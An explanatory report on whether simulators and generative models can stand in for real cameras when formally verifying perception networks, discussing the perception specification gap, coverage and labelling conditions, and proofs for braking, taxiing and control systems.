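# Do simulators and generative models solve the problem of specifying perception, or only move it?

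## Why "detect every pedestrian" cannot be written as a formal requirement

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated requirement. Chip designers have relied on it for decades, and since about 2017 a research field has developed to apply it to neural networks, the trained programs that do most of today's computer vision. Such proofs would clearly be useful for self-driving cars, but they are hard to get because the requirements people care about use everyday words like "pedestrian". A camera outputs an array of numbers, and nobody has written down which arrays show a pedestrian.

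One response is to replace the camera's real surroundings with a driving simulator or a neural network that generates images. The proof then covers every image the model can produce. Critics object that someone still has to show that the model's pedestrians include all the real ones, which seems to require the same missing definition of a pedestrian.

The example throughout is a car's automatic braking system. Its camera feeds a neural network, the detector, and the car brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian ahead. The maker allows the system to operate only under stated conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic, which engineers call its *operational design domain*. In this example, the domain is city streets in daylight below 50 km/h. The people on those streets include a wheelchair user and someone in a bulky costume. Both count as pedestrians, and the car must brake for both.

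### Proofs and tests

A formal specification of a neural network pairs a condition on the input with a condition on the output. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls them the precondition and the postcondition. With f for the network, P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the claim to be proved as

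for all x in ℝᵐ: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

where m is the number of values in the input. An input that makes P true and Q false is a counterexample, and one is enough to sink the claim.

In Albarghouthi's toy example, a program adds 1 to x, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The postcondition fails at x = 0.1, where the result is 1.1. A tester who draws x at random between −10 and 0.1 could easily miss this, because only values above 0 fail. Those values make up about 1% of the range, so a hundred draws will all pass more than a third of the time. A verifier (software that reasons about the whole set of permitted inputs at once) either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) say the great advantage of verification over statistical evaluation is that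 its results also hold for unseen data and corner cases.

Testing is still useful because it can find failures. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, report over 1,000 simulated runs of a real driving system with a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. The system violated a safety requirement in several dozen of them. But even if it had passed every run, it could still have failed in a variation that wasn't tested.

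For some networks, people can write the precondition fairly easily. The standard case is an aircraft collision-avoidance network whose inputs are distances, speeds and angles. One property that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017 covers cases where the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the network's own aircraft is fast (a speed value of at least 1,145) and the intruder is slow (at most 60). In these cases, the network's score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. The network selects the action with the lowest score, so this requirement is meant to prevent needless swerves. Three inequalities are enough to express the precondition because every quantity in it is an input to the network. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that this network receives the intruder's existence and position as data, so the problem of perception does not arise. Even here,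 choosing the properties required domain experts, and Albarghouthi says he is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

### The perception specification gap

For the braking system, the requirement would start "for every image x that contains a pedestrian", and the precondition P would have to pick out those images. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write the attempt as ∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x)), where the first question mark stands for that set of images and the second for the property Φ that the output must satisfy. Φ is unspecified because "all pedestrians detected" depends on how many pedestrians are in x and where they are, and that information is not given with the pixels.

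Without the precondition, the requirement would have to hold for every possible array, and even tiny pictures allow an enormous number of them. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, study an aircraft that steers by images of 8 by 16 grey pixels. At 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10³⁰⁸ such images, and nearly all of them look like static. An attempt to prove a property over such a set usually fails, and *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that it fails without producing a useful counterexample. The requirement should cover only the small part of the set that the camera will produce. Researchers call this part the data manifold, and Cordeiro and colleagues write that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition.

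The usual workaround is robustness. Take a known picture x̂ and require that the output barely change for any image close to it:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

This is a valid formal specification, and verifiers can often prove it for small ε. But it protects the braking system only against slight changes to existing photographs. If the person in a photograph takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than ε. The specification also doesn't cover a wheelchair user who appears in none of the photographs, because there is no image to define a neighbourhood around.

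There is also reason to think more effort on P will not help. A rule that takes an array of pixels and returns "true" if they show a pedestrian and "false" otherwise would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so a team that could write it would not need a neural network. Xie and colleagues make this argument about stop signs, where the rule would have to capture every position, shape and orientation of the sign in pixels.

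The argument is good, but it applies only to rules that a computer can evaluate on an image, and a definition can be correct without being such a rule. An example is "x contains a pedestrian if some street scene with a pedestrian in it would make the camera record x." This defines the set of images that contain pedestrians without giving a practical way to detect them. But making the definition formal requires a formal account of street scenes, the pedestrians in them and how a camera turns them into pixels. Simulators and generative models offer a substitute for that account.

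This report uses *perception specification gap* to mean the lack of a formal definition, over raw sensor data, of the concepts in a safety requirement. Newer and stronger networks have not closed the gap. In May 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* still listed formal specification over learned representations as an open challenge. Xie and colleagues work around the gap by training a second network to recognise stop signs, then proving that the car's network decelerates whenever the second network outputs a detection. The proof is valid, but it does not cover stop signs that the second network misses.

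### Stand-ins for the world

An *input model* is anything that stands in for the real source of images in a proof or a test.

The oldest kind is the *simulator*, a hand-built program that turns a scene description into sensor data. In CARLA, a commonly used open-source driving simulator, the user decides which walkers and vehicles to place, where they go and what the weather is. Such descriptions are short. Fremont and colleagues describe a hesitating pedestrian in a few lines of code that fix a starting point, a heading at 90 degrees to the road, and ranges for the distance walked and the length of the pause. In the scenario file format of ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, *Class Pedestrian* requires a category, a bounding box and a mass, with an optional role such as police. An engineer can therefore know whether the scene contains a pedestrian before any image exists, and can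 put that answer into a precondition.

A *generative model* learns from recorded or simulated data to produce new sensor data from a state, a prompt or random numbers. Waymo (2026) describes a large one that generates both camera images and lidar (laser range) data, which its engineers control with text prompts, driving actions and scene layouts. The model learns details such as how a wet coat looks at dusk from video, so nobody has to program them. The generators used in formal proofs are far smaller. The one in the taxiing study by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two *latent variables*, which are numerical inputs that control variation that the other two inputs do not determine. Each latent variable ranges from −0.8 to 0.8.

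Neural rendering relies more directly on recorded data. In 3D Gaussian splatting, software fits a cloud of soft coloured blobs to the images from one real drive, and the user then supplies a new camera path through the reconstructed scene. The resulting images can be very faithful near the original route. Waymo, which is promoting a rival method, reports that they break down when the new route strays too far, because the recording lacks the necessary views. That explanation is hard to dispute, since if no camera saw behind a parked van, the software has no images from which to reconstruct that area. A recording also lacks a scene description, so someone has to add the labels afterwards.

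### Verification and validation

Suppose a hospital orders a lift and specifies a brake that can hold eight passengers at 75 kg each, or 600 kg in all. An engineer calculates that the brake can hold more than 600 kg. This is *verification*, which checks that a system or model meets a stated specification. Then two porters wheel in a bed with a patient, a ventilator and a battery pack. Whether 600 kg was the right figure for this building is a question for *validation*, which checks that a specification or model fits the part of the world and the purpose it is meant for. To answer it, someone has to weigh the beds, since repeating the brake calculation would not settle it.

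Given an input model, proving that the detector catches every pedestrian the simulator can generate is verification, and checking that the simulator generates pedestrians as they occur on real streets is validation. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the two separately. One number bounds the chance that the modelled system violates its safety property, and the other is the probability that the system, in its new surroundings, lies inside the model. If that probability is low, even a very good safety bound is of little use.

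### What carries a proof from the model to the street

We need some notation to state the two conditions that connect the proof to the world. Let w be a real street scene in the operational design domain, and let c(w) be the camera's image of it. H(w) means that a competent person would say the scene contains a pedestrian. The input model g turns a scene description s and latent variables z into an image g(s, z), and L(s) means that the description lists a pedestrian. The function d measures how far apart two images are, and ε is a tolerance.

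The verifier proves a statement about the model, with some slack around each generated image:

for all s, z and x: if L(s) and d(x, g(s, z)) ≤ ε, then f reports a pedestrian in x.

**Coverage** is the condition that every real input of the relevant kind has a close enough match among the things the model can produce:

for every w with H(w), there are s and z such that d(c(w), g(s, z)) ≤ ε.

**Correct labelling** is the condition that the description behind a generated image says what a competent person would say of the matching real scene:

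if d(c(w), g(s, z)) ≤ ε, then L(s) holds if and only if H(w) does.

Suppose a real scene contains a pedestrian. Coverage means the model can produce an image within ε of what the camera records, and correct labelling means the description behind that image lists a pedestrian. The proof therefore applies to the camera's image, and the detector reports a pedestrian. Ruling out missed pedestrians uses only one half of the labelling condition, that H(w) implies L(s). The other half guards against false alarms, such as braking for a life-size poster of a person.

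The critics' regress argument relies on the fact that H appears in both conditions and nobody has a formula for it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues, who propose using the simulator as the specification, consider requiring the model to reach every image. They reject this because most pixel arrays are noise and nobody can specify which ones are plausible. They instead require simulated data to be realistic and representative, but this requirement doesn't include a test for either property.

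How closely a generated image must match the camera's depends on the detector, and pixel-by-pixel agreement may be unnecessary. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, train an image generator so that their controller acts on the generated image much as it would on the camera's. Comparing images by the controller's response is a sensible choice of d. But their training target is an average over sampled states, while coverage must hold for every scene, including unusual ones.

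Wheelchair users are one example of an unusual pedestrian. *X World Accessibility Vision and Autonomy Meet* (2021) reports that people with disabilities were at that time entirely absent from the large datasets for pedestrian detection. A generator trained on such data would have had no examples of wheelchair users to learn from. In a simulator, an engineer can add the wheelchair by hand, and CARLA's source code has a setting for it. If the wheelchair's 3D files are missing, CARLA logs a warning and shows an ordinary pedestrian instead. An engineer who overlooked the warning could run every scene description with the setting on and believe that wheelchair users were covered, even though every image showed someone on foot, correctly labelled "pedestrian". When the files are present, the code attaches the wheelchair and then tags it in a separate step, because newly attached parts have no tag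 for the simulator's record of what each pixel shows. Without that step, the labels would be incomplete.

Waymo shows a simulated pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, so its model can produce at least one person in a bulky costume. Full coverage would include all the costumes people will wear on the streets where the car will drive, such as cardboard robots and football mascots. Labels are also less reliable with a generative model than with a hand-built simulator, where the program places a human figure because the description lists one. If the text prompt is for a pedestrian in a dinosaur suit, a person has to look at the result to check whether the generator drew that or just a small dinosaur. People will not always agree, since a mascot standing still beside a shop door may pass for a statue at forty metres.

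## The view that a simulator can serve as the specification

Nobody can write a formula that picks out images of pedestrians, but a simulator's scene description lists the pedestrians before the simulator draws them. People who favor using a simulator as the specification hold that this list is all a specification needs, because the requirement can refer to scene descriptions and the simulator links each description to an image.

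Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, state the idea in general terms. They start from a set S of states of the world and an observation process g, which gives the inputs that a sensor could record in each state. The correct answers for an input x are then the ones that hold in some state that could have produced it:

f̂(x) = {λ(s) : s ∈ S and x ∈ g(s)},

where λ(s) is whatever the network should report about state s. In general nobody can compute this set from the pixels, and Yang and Rinard say that the network's purpose is to approximate it. But S, g and λ determine the set anyway, much as a street scene determines what the camera records.

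### From scene to image and back

Girard-Satabin and colleagues apply the same idea to driving simulators in *CAMUS*, which stands for Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators. Their scene description s lists the road, the number and positions of pedestrians, the weather and everything else that varies. In a realistic simulator, this could run to millions of variables. The simulator g turns s into an image, and a perception unit p turns the image back into an estimate of the scene. The requirement takes the form

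for all s in S: Φ(s, p(g(s))).

Φ can now express "all pedestrians detected" because it compares the perception unit's output with the list of pedestrians in s.

The best reason to use a simulator in a proof as well as in testing is that a proof can cover combinations of conditions that a tester might not think of. One motivation for *CAMUS* was a fatal crash in which a partially self-driving car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A proof over all s would cover that combination, provided that truck colour and sky brightness are among the variables.

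The strictest version of Φ requires the perception unit to recover the whole description:

for all s in S: p(g(s)) = s.

This is often impossible. If a parked van completely hides a pedestrian, the image is the same as it would be with nobody there, and p cannot return two different answers for one image. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore allow p to ignore irrelevant parameters, such as image noise and decoration, and allow its estimates to be slightly wrong:

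for all s in S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

They add that this version does not require every scene to have its own image, but that is true only for scenes that are nearly alike. If s₁ and s₂ produce the same image, a single answer can be within ε of both only when ‖s₁ − s₂‖ ≤ 2ε. The requirement therefore has to exclude hidden pedestrians. A simulator can help by counting how many pixels of each pedestrian are visible, but someone still has to decide how much of a child behind a van must be visible before the car has to brake.

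A separate reasoning unit r chooses how to drive from the estimated scene. One proof shows that p recovers every simulated scene to within ε, and another shows that r obeys the driving rules even when its input contains errors up to that size. The inputs to r are counts and positions, so the second proof resembles the one for the aircraft collision-avoidance network. If a maker sells the car in a country with different traffic rules, only r needs a new proof. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that a single network from image to steering command can be much more efficient. They defend the split by comparing it to restrictions that safety-critical programmers already accept, such as using only loops with a fixed limit.

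The perception unit can also be verified against several simulators, since all of them record the number and positions of pedestrians. A fault in how one simulator draws people may not appear in the others, so a proof against several gives more assurance than a proof against one.

### The one-pixel obstacles

*CAMUS* includes a toy problem in which the images are N × N grids of black and white pixels, and each white pixel is an obstacle. The network must output "change direction" if an obstacle lies in the bottom half of the image, and "no change" otherwise. The simulator is a short Python script that draws obstacles at given positions.

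The first version of the paper, from November 2019, described this problem but left the results for later. Girard-Satabin and colleagues reported results for N = 3, 5 and 7 in the version they published at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. They used four general-purpose solvers to search for a picture in which the network misses an obstacle in the bottom half. One solver, Z3, proved that no such picture exists for any of the three sizes, taking 0.04, 30 and 434 seconds respectively. A second solver proved this for the two smaller sizes but reached the one-hour limit on the largest. The other two did not prove it for any size. The networks for the two larger grids were trained on only 500 pictures, so the proofs cover many pictures that were not in their training data.

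It is less clear how many pictures the proof covers. The paper gives a total of 19,650 for N = 7, which is exactly the number of 7 × 7 pictures with at most three obstacles. Running the network on all of them would be quicker than a seven-minute proof. But the part of the formula that the paper prints only requires each pixel to be 0 or 1, which would allow 2⁴⁹ pictures, or about 560 trillion. If the solver covered all of those, it checked more pictures than testing could.

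The toy problem avoids the perception specification gap. An obstacle in it is a white pixel, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues say the obstacle has a formal definition. The solver reasoned about a constraint on the pixels instead of a simulator. The team left translating a real simulator into logic for future work.

### Putting the camera inside the proof

A few months before *CAMUS* appeared, Yang and Rinard had included a model of a simple camera in a proof. The world they model is a straight road with three painted lines. The camera can move about two metres to either side of the centre line and turn up to 60 degrees each way. A network takes a 32 × 32 greyscale image and estimates the camera's offset and angle.

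To prove a bound on the network's error, they divide the possible camera positions into 960,000 small cells. For each cell, they calculate the range of values that every pixel can take as the camera moves within it. A solver then bounds the network's output over all images within those ranges. Comparing those bounds with the offsets and angles in the cell gives the largest possible error. The solver took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

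For every image this camera model can produce, the network's estimate is wrong by at most about 63 cm and 7.13 degrees. An error of 63 cm is serious in a lane 2.5 metres wide, but the offset error is at most about 13 cm in 99% of the state space. Sampling found actual errors of about 46 cm and 4.08 degrees, so the proved bounds are not extremely loose.

Yang and Rinard expect the method to suit problems with few variables and a precisely modelled camera. Adding a pedestrian who could stand at any of 100 positions along the road and 100 across it would multiply the number of cells by 10,000, and the same machines would then need about 17 years.

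Later researchers have handled more complicated cameras. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) represents a perspective camera's geometry as a neural network with hand-set weights and joins it to an aircraft's landing controller, so existing verifiers can treat the two as one network. Others train an image generator to stand in for the camera, as in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021).

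*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper limits for the colour of each pixel over a range of camera positions, in scenes made of the coloured blobs of 3D Gaussian splatting. The renderer sorts the blobs by distance, and their order can change as the camera moves. If the calculation allows every possible order, several blobs of different colours can all count as frontmost, and the upper limit may drift to white. The method avoids this by comparing blobs in pairs, and the software handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs. This is progress on the work that *CAMUS* postponed, but proving something about a detector over the resulting set of images is a further step.

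### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues do without a scene description altogether. They call the second network in their stop-sign proof a *specification network*. With h for this network and f for the network under test, the requirement is

for all x: if h(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

Their software translates both networks into one logical formula and searches for an image that makes h answer "yes" while f does something else.

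Xie and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using very small networks. The traffic-sign images had 16 × 16 pixels, the tested network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification network had three layers of 5. Whenever the specification network detected a particular sign, the tested network had to classify the image as that sign. All the tested networks passed on traffic signs, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the low resolution. On the digits, every attempt produced a counterexample except one, which ran out of time. A pass is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the specification network is, because any network meets the requirement if the specification network never detects anything.

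Specification networks can also help exclude meaningless images. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild its training images, and it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Xie and colleagues applied a requirement about confident classification only to images that an autoencoder could rebuild well. The counterexamples they show for digits under this restriction look like digits, whereas those they found without it were often random noise.

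A proof against a specification network can limit how often the tested network misses stop signs on real roads. If the tested network fails to brake for a real stop sign, the specification network must have missed that sign too, because otherwise the image would be a counterexample to the proved statement. So if the specification network misses one real sign in 10,000, the tested network misses at most one in 10,000 under the same conditions. This argument does not need the coverage condition, because the proof applies to every possible array of pixels. One careful measurement of the specification network's miss rate would also limit the miss rate of every later network for which the same statement is proved.

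But an engineer could get the same guarantee without a proof by running both networks in the car and braking whenever either one detects a sign. The car would brake for every false alarm from the specification network, but it would also do so with any other network that meets the requirement. A proof is more useful if the specification network is too large to run in the car, but a network of that size would be far too large for a verifier tested on networks of a few dozen neurons.

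Signs that both networks miss are a more basic problem, because a shared error never shows up as a counterexample. Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. Different data will help only if the two datasets have different gaps. In 2021, wheelchair users were missing from all the large pedestrian datasets, so two networks trained on different ones could easily have shared a weakness in detecting them.

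*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* contains a small example of a specification that reproduces an error made by the network being tested. The specification uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to measure how strongly an image shows concepts such as wheels or ears. To keep the proof manageable, the researchers convert the tested network's internal representation into CLIP's format and apply the concepts to that, instead of running CLIP on the image. In one case, the network misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly when run on the image, but the converted representation also gave "ship". The researchers accept that their verification is sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the concepts, and use statistical tests to check that interpretation against human labels.

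### The argument from stipulation

Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could provide specification networks as official references. This suggests a stronger defence of the whole approach. The regulator would be defining "pedestrian", so its simulator or network would not have to match an earlier definition.

Law and engineering often settle vague or disputed terms by reference to an object. Until 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris defined the kilogram. Regulators test automatic braking with standard dummies on a track, and a maker can pass without proving that the dummy resembles every pedestrian. A simulator could serve the same purpose with far more variety, since it can draw people of many sizes in many poses, and a proof could cover all of them. The law would then require the system to detect every pedestrian that the agreed simulator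 can draw under the stated conditions.

This view has much in its favour. Makers would know what they had to prove, and an outside inspector could check the proof. The definition would also be public, which would make it much easier to criticise and correct than one hidden in a company's training data. If it left out wheelchair users, for example, a disability group could point that out. Once the regulator added them, every maker would have to produce a new proof.

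The argument works for compliance, but not for safety. The cylinder could define the kilogram because nothing outside it could show that the definition was false. A braking rule exists to stop cars from hitting people, who are on the street whether or not the simulator can draw them. Suppose the official simulator, like CARLA with its wheelchair files missing, draws wheelchair users on foot. A car that never detects wheelchair users could pass the official proof and still hit one. The agreement might settle whether the maker had broken the rule, but it would not make the car safer for wheelchair users.

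An official simulator would also give makers a reason to tune their detectors to it. Something similar happened with European diesel cars, many of which met the emissions limit in the laboratory and far exceeded it on the road.

Stipulating that the simulator is the specification comes much closer to ensuring safety when the real objects are made to a standard, as stop signs are. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) describe a stop sign as eight flat polygons and calculate its image from the camera's focal length and resolution. They use this model to train a network that estimates where the camera is relative to the sign, and they prove a limit on the error. The limit applies if the sign is fully visible, the camera stays within a stated region, and the black-and-white image differs from the calculated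 one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. In a test with a real event camera, which records changes in brightness, the estimates were consistent with the limit.

Xie and colleagues called a pixel-level description of all stop signs extremely difficult, if not impossible. Santa Cruz and colleagues succeed with a much narrower task, and they benefit from road authorities ordering signs made to a fixed design. If a sign is bent or half covered in snow, the authority can replace or clean it so that the street matches the model again, which isn't possible with pedestrians.

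Girard-Satabin and colleagues do not claim that choosing a simulator makes it adequate. They define realistic data as data that "should look like real-world images", and representative data as data that cover "the various cases the model has to take into account". They warn that a network trained on unrealistic images could fit itself to the simulator's simplified version of the world. They also argue that any handmade definition or model of pedestrians would be tedious to build and still incomplete, a criticism that applies equally to a hand-built simulator.

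## What is proved when a generative model replaces the camera

A flight or driving simulator is too complicated for a verifier to analyse directly, which is why *CAMUS* left translating one into logic for future work. One way around this is to train a small neural network to imitate the simulator's images, since verifiers are built to analyse neural networks. Four Stanford researchers did this in 2021 in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, and later studies still use their work as a baseline. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz behind the 2017 collision-avoidance properties.)

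### An aircraft that steers by camera

Katz and colleagues study a small Cessna taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the runway. A fixed formula, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, turns these estimates into a steering angle that brings the aircraft back towards the centre line. They wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centre line, and that it ends up near the centre line.

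Both requirements are about positions, so they are easy to write down. But the controller's input is a picture, so the proof also has to specify which pictures the camera can take from each position. Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 pictures from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, at positions up to 11 m from the centre line and headings up to 30 degrees either way. All the pictures come from the same 200-metre stretch of one runway. The team cropped them, removed the colour and shrank them to 8 × 16 pixels in a way that brightens the runway markings.

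They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the pictures. In a GAN, a discriminator learns to distinguish a generator's pictures from the training pictures, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator gets wrong. The generator's inputs here are p, θ and two latent variables between −1 and 1, which are meant to capture differences between pictures with the same p and θ, such as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. Most verifiers cannot handle this kind of generator, so the team trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to copy its output.

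Connecting the simple generator to the controller gives a single network whose four inputs are p, θ and the two latent variables. The 128 pixels are now in one of the middle layers, so the verifier only has to cover ranges of those four inputs.

The proof divides the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and half a degree tall. For each cell, the verifier calculates the smallest and largest steering angle that the controller can choose, over all states in the cell and all permitted values of the latent variables. Those limits go into the equations of motion,

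p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed, L is the 5 m between the front and back wheels, and Δt is the time step. This gives a box of positions and headings that the aircraft could have one step later, and every cell that the box touches counts as reachable. The method always rounds outwards. It may therefore include cells that the aircraft never enters, but it cannot leave out a cell that the aircraft does enter.

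Katz and colleagues start with every position on the runway and every heading within 10 degrees of straight. The set of reachable cells shrinks towards the centre line and stops changing after 16 seconds. If the set is the same at two successive steps, it will stay the same, so a finite calculation gives a result for all later times.

A related calculation shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. The method is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge with its nose pointing outwards, because it would probably roll off before it could turn.

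### The theorem and its quantifiers

To write out the result about reaching the centre, let s be the pair (p, θ) and g(s, z) the picture that the simple generator produces from s and latent variables z. Let π(x) be the steering angle that the controller computes from a picture x, and D(s, φ) the aircraft's state one step later. Katz and colleagues prove that

for every s₀ with |p₀| ≤ 10 m and |θ₀| ≤ 10°, and every sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, … in [−0.8, 0.8]²:

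if sₜ₊₁ = D(sₜ, π(g(sₜ, zₜ))) at every step t, then sₜ is in R at every step from 16 seconds on,

where R is a small set of cells around the centre line.

The latent variables can take new values at every step, so the theorem even covers sequences in which the centre-line dashes flicker at random. Katz and colleagues also simulated nine runs, all of which ended near the centre.

The theorem does not include the real camera and, taken literally, covers only pictures that the generator can reproduce exactly. The generator has four inputs, so its pictures form a very thin slice of the 128-dimensional space of all pictures. Katz and colleagues accept that it is unlikely to reproduce even its training pictures exactly, and they measure how close it comes. Their proof sets the tolerance ε in the coverage condition to zero, and coverage then almost certainly fails. They leave adding a margin for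 pixel noise to future work.

However, the conclusion could still hold on a real runway under a weaker condition. For each cell K, the calculation uses only two facts about the pictures, the smallest and largest steering angles they lead to, φmin(K) and φmax(K). If the aircraft moves as the equations predict, the conclusion therefore holds for any camera that satisfies

for every scene w with the aircraft's state in K: φmin(K) ≤ π(c(w)) ≤ φmax(K),

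where c(w) is the picture the camera takes. Engineers could test this on photographs from a real wing camera, though they could never test every scene. The evidence that Katz and colleagues give is looser. They plot the controller's estimates for X-Plane pictures and for generated ones, and find a similar amount of scatter in both.

The theorem covers "every step from 16 seconds on", but at 5 m/s the aircraft crosses the 200-metre stretch in 40 seconds. The distance travelled along the runway is not part of the state, so the theorem describes an endless runway that always looks like those 200 metres.

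### Where people decided what a runway looks like

The latent variables ranged from −1 to 1 in training, but the theorem covers only −0.8 to 0.8. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range after seeing their initial verification results, because the generator often produced pictures with "undesirable artifacts" near the edges. This removed 36% of the latent square, and they report that it did not significantly worsen the match with the training pictures.

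This was a reasonable decision, since a proof that fails on a smudge no camera would record is not useful. But somebody had to judge, without a formula, which pictures were smudges and which were runways. An odd picture could also be realistic, showing a wet patch or a skid mark, for example, and removing it would make the proof easier by leaving out something a real camera could record.

Choosing the training pictures required a similar judgement. Katz and colleagues criticise proofs about pixel noise for not covering changes in lighting and skid marks, but they leave other weather and other times of day to future work. Their generator can learn only the variation that X-Plane renders along the chosen stretch.

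At least two models stand between the proof and a real runway. X-Plane simulates the runway, and the generator imitates X-Plane's pictures. The verifier analyses a third model, a simple network that copies the original generator. Even a generator that imitated X-Plane perfectly would reproduce any mistakes in how X-Plane draws tarmac, and comparing its pictures with X-Plane's would not reveal them.

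### Tighter proofs about the same generator

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) would like to prove that a network gives the right answer for every image of a car 5 metres ahead. They can state this formally only for the images that one particular generator can produce, and they acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. Their paper is about making proofs about the generator's images more precise.

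The original method is imprecise partly because it treats the steering angle and the position within a cell as independent. Suppose the controller steers slightly right when the aircraft is at the left side of a cell, and slightly left when it is at the right side. The method keeps only the range of steering angles, so it also covers an aircraft at the right side that steers further right. It also loses precision by rounding outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues track which steering angle goes with which position, and analyse two steps together before rounding.

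When rerun from the same starting positions, the original method settled after 22 seconds on 661 cells, while the two-step method settled after 26 seconds on only 240. This precision can decide whether a proof succeeds. With cells twice as wide and twice as tall, the two-step method could still show that the aircraft stays on the runway, but the original method could not. The two-step method needed about 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 hours for a version that analyses one step at a time.

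None of this involved a new comparison between the generator and a real runway, and the tighter result may be harder to apply to one. The original conclusion holds for any camera that keeps the steering angle within each cell's limits. The two-step method also depends on how the steering angle varies within a cell, so a camera could stay within the limits and still violate the new proof's assumptions.

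Cai and colleagues also study a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle ahead. They describe the car's state by its distance from the vehicle, up to 60 m, and its speed, up to 30 m/s, and divide the possible states into 10,000 cells. The images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the controller acts 20 times a second. In simulation, they found collisions starting from 3,463 of the cells, which left 6,537 that might be safe.

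The one-step method could not prove that any of them was safe, even when the car was far away and almost stationary. Each cell covers 60 cm of distance, and a slow car moves less than a centimetre in a twentieth of a second. A car right beside a boundary could still cross it in that time, so the method counts the next cell as reachable. At the following step, it allows for a car anywhere in that next cell, including right beside the next boundary. After about a hundred steps, the method treats an almost stationary car as able to have travelled 60 metres and hit the obstacle.

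Analysing three steps together reduced this problem, and Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe. They could not decide 3,868 cells, about 39% of the total. When they lowered the control rate from 20 to 5 times a second, the undecided share fell to 3.5%, because the car moves further between steps and less of the error comes from rounding. But the slower controller was slightly worse at braking, with 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation. So the share of cells a method can decide is a poor guide to how safe the car is.

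The range of images in the braking proof is also very small. Its generator has four latent variables, which stand for everything about the scene except the distance, such as the weather and the look of the car ahead. The paper describes each variable as drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw would put all four in that range about four times in a billion. Unless these variables have little effect on the images, the proof covers almost none of the variety the generator can produce. Cai and colleagues list wider ranges as future work.

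### Removing the latent variables

*Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues against using latent variables for verification. Nobody knows what a given latent value means physically, so the right range of values is unknown too. If the range is wide, the verifier has to consider a huge set of images, and the reachable sets grow until they are useless. The paper's *deterministic world model* has no latent variables and produces exactly one image for each state.

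The tests used small control problems from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated environments for training controllers. In one of them, CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. Running the system from 100 points in each starting cell, with Gym's own images, showed which cells really succeed. On CartPole, the verifier certified 85% of the successful cells with the deterministic model and 76% with a GAN, and it certified no unsuccessful cells with either.

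The GAN comparison depends partly on the range of the GAN's latent variables, which Geng and colleagues set at −0.8 to 0.8 because the taxiing study had used that range. Katz and colleagues had chosen it for that study by looking at faults in one generator's runway pictures, which does not justify using it for a different generator that draws poles on carts. This supports the complaint that the ranges are arbitrary, but it also means the GAN might have done better with another range.

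Removing the latent variables makes the proof easier, but it also removes variety that a real camera would record. If a model produces one image for each distance to a pedestrian, the pedestrian at a given distance always wears the same coat under the same sky. Geng and colleagues accept that a deterministic model may leave a larger gap between its images and the real camera's.

The gap between the model and the original system is measured by running both from the same random starting points and recording how far apart they drift. The final reachable set is then enlarged by a margin intended to cover the drift in 95% of runs. With this margin, the share of successful CartPole cells that can be certified drops from 85% to 13%, because small errors grow quickly when a pole is balancing. On MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, the share falls only from 96% to 94%.

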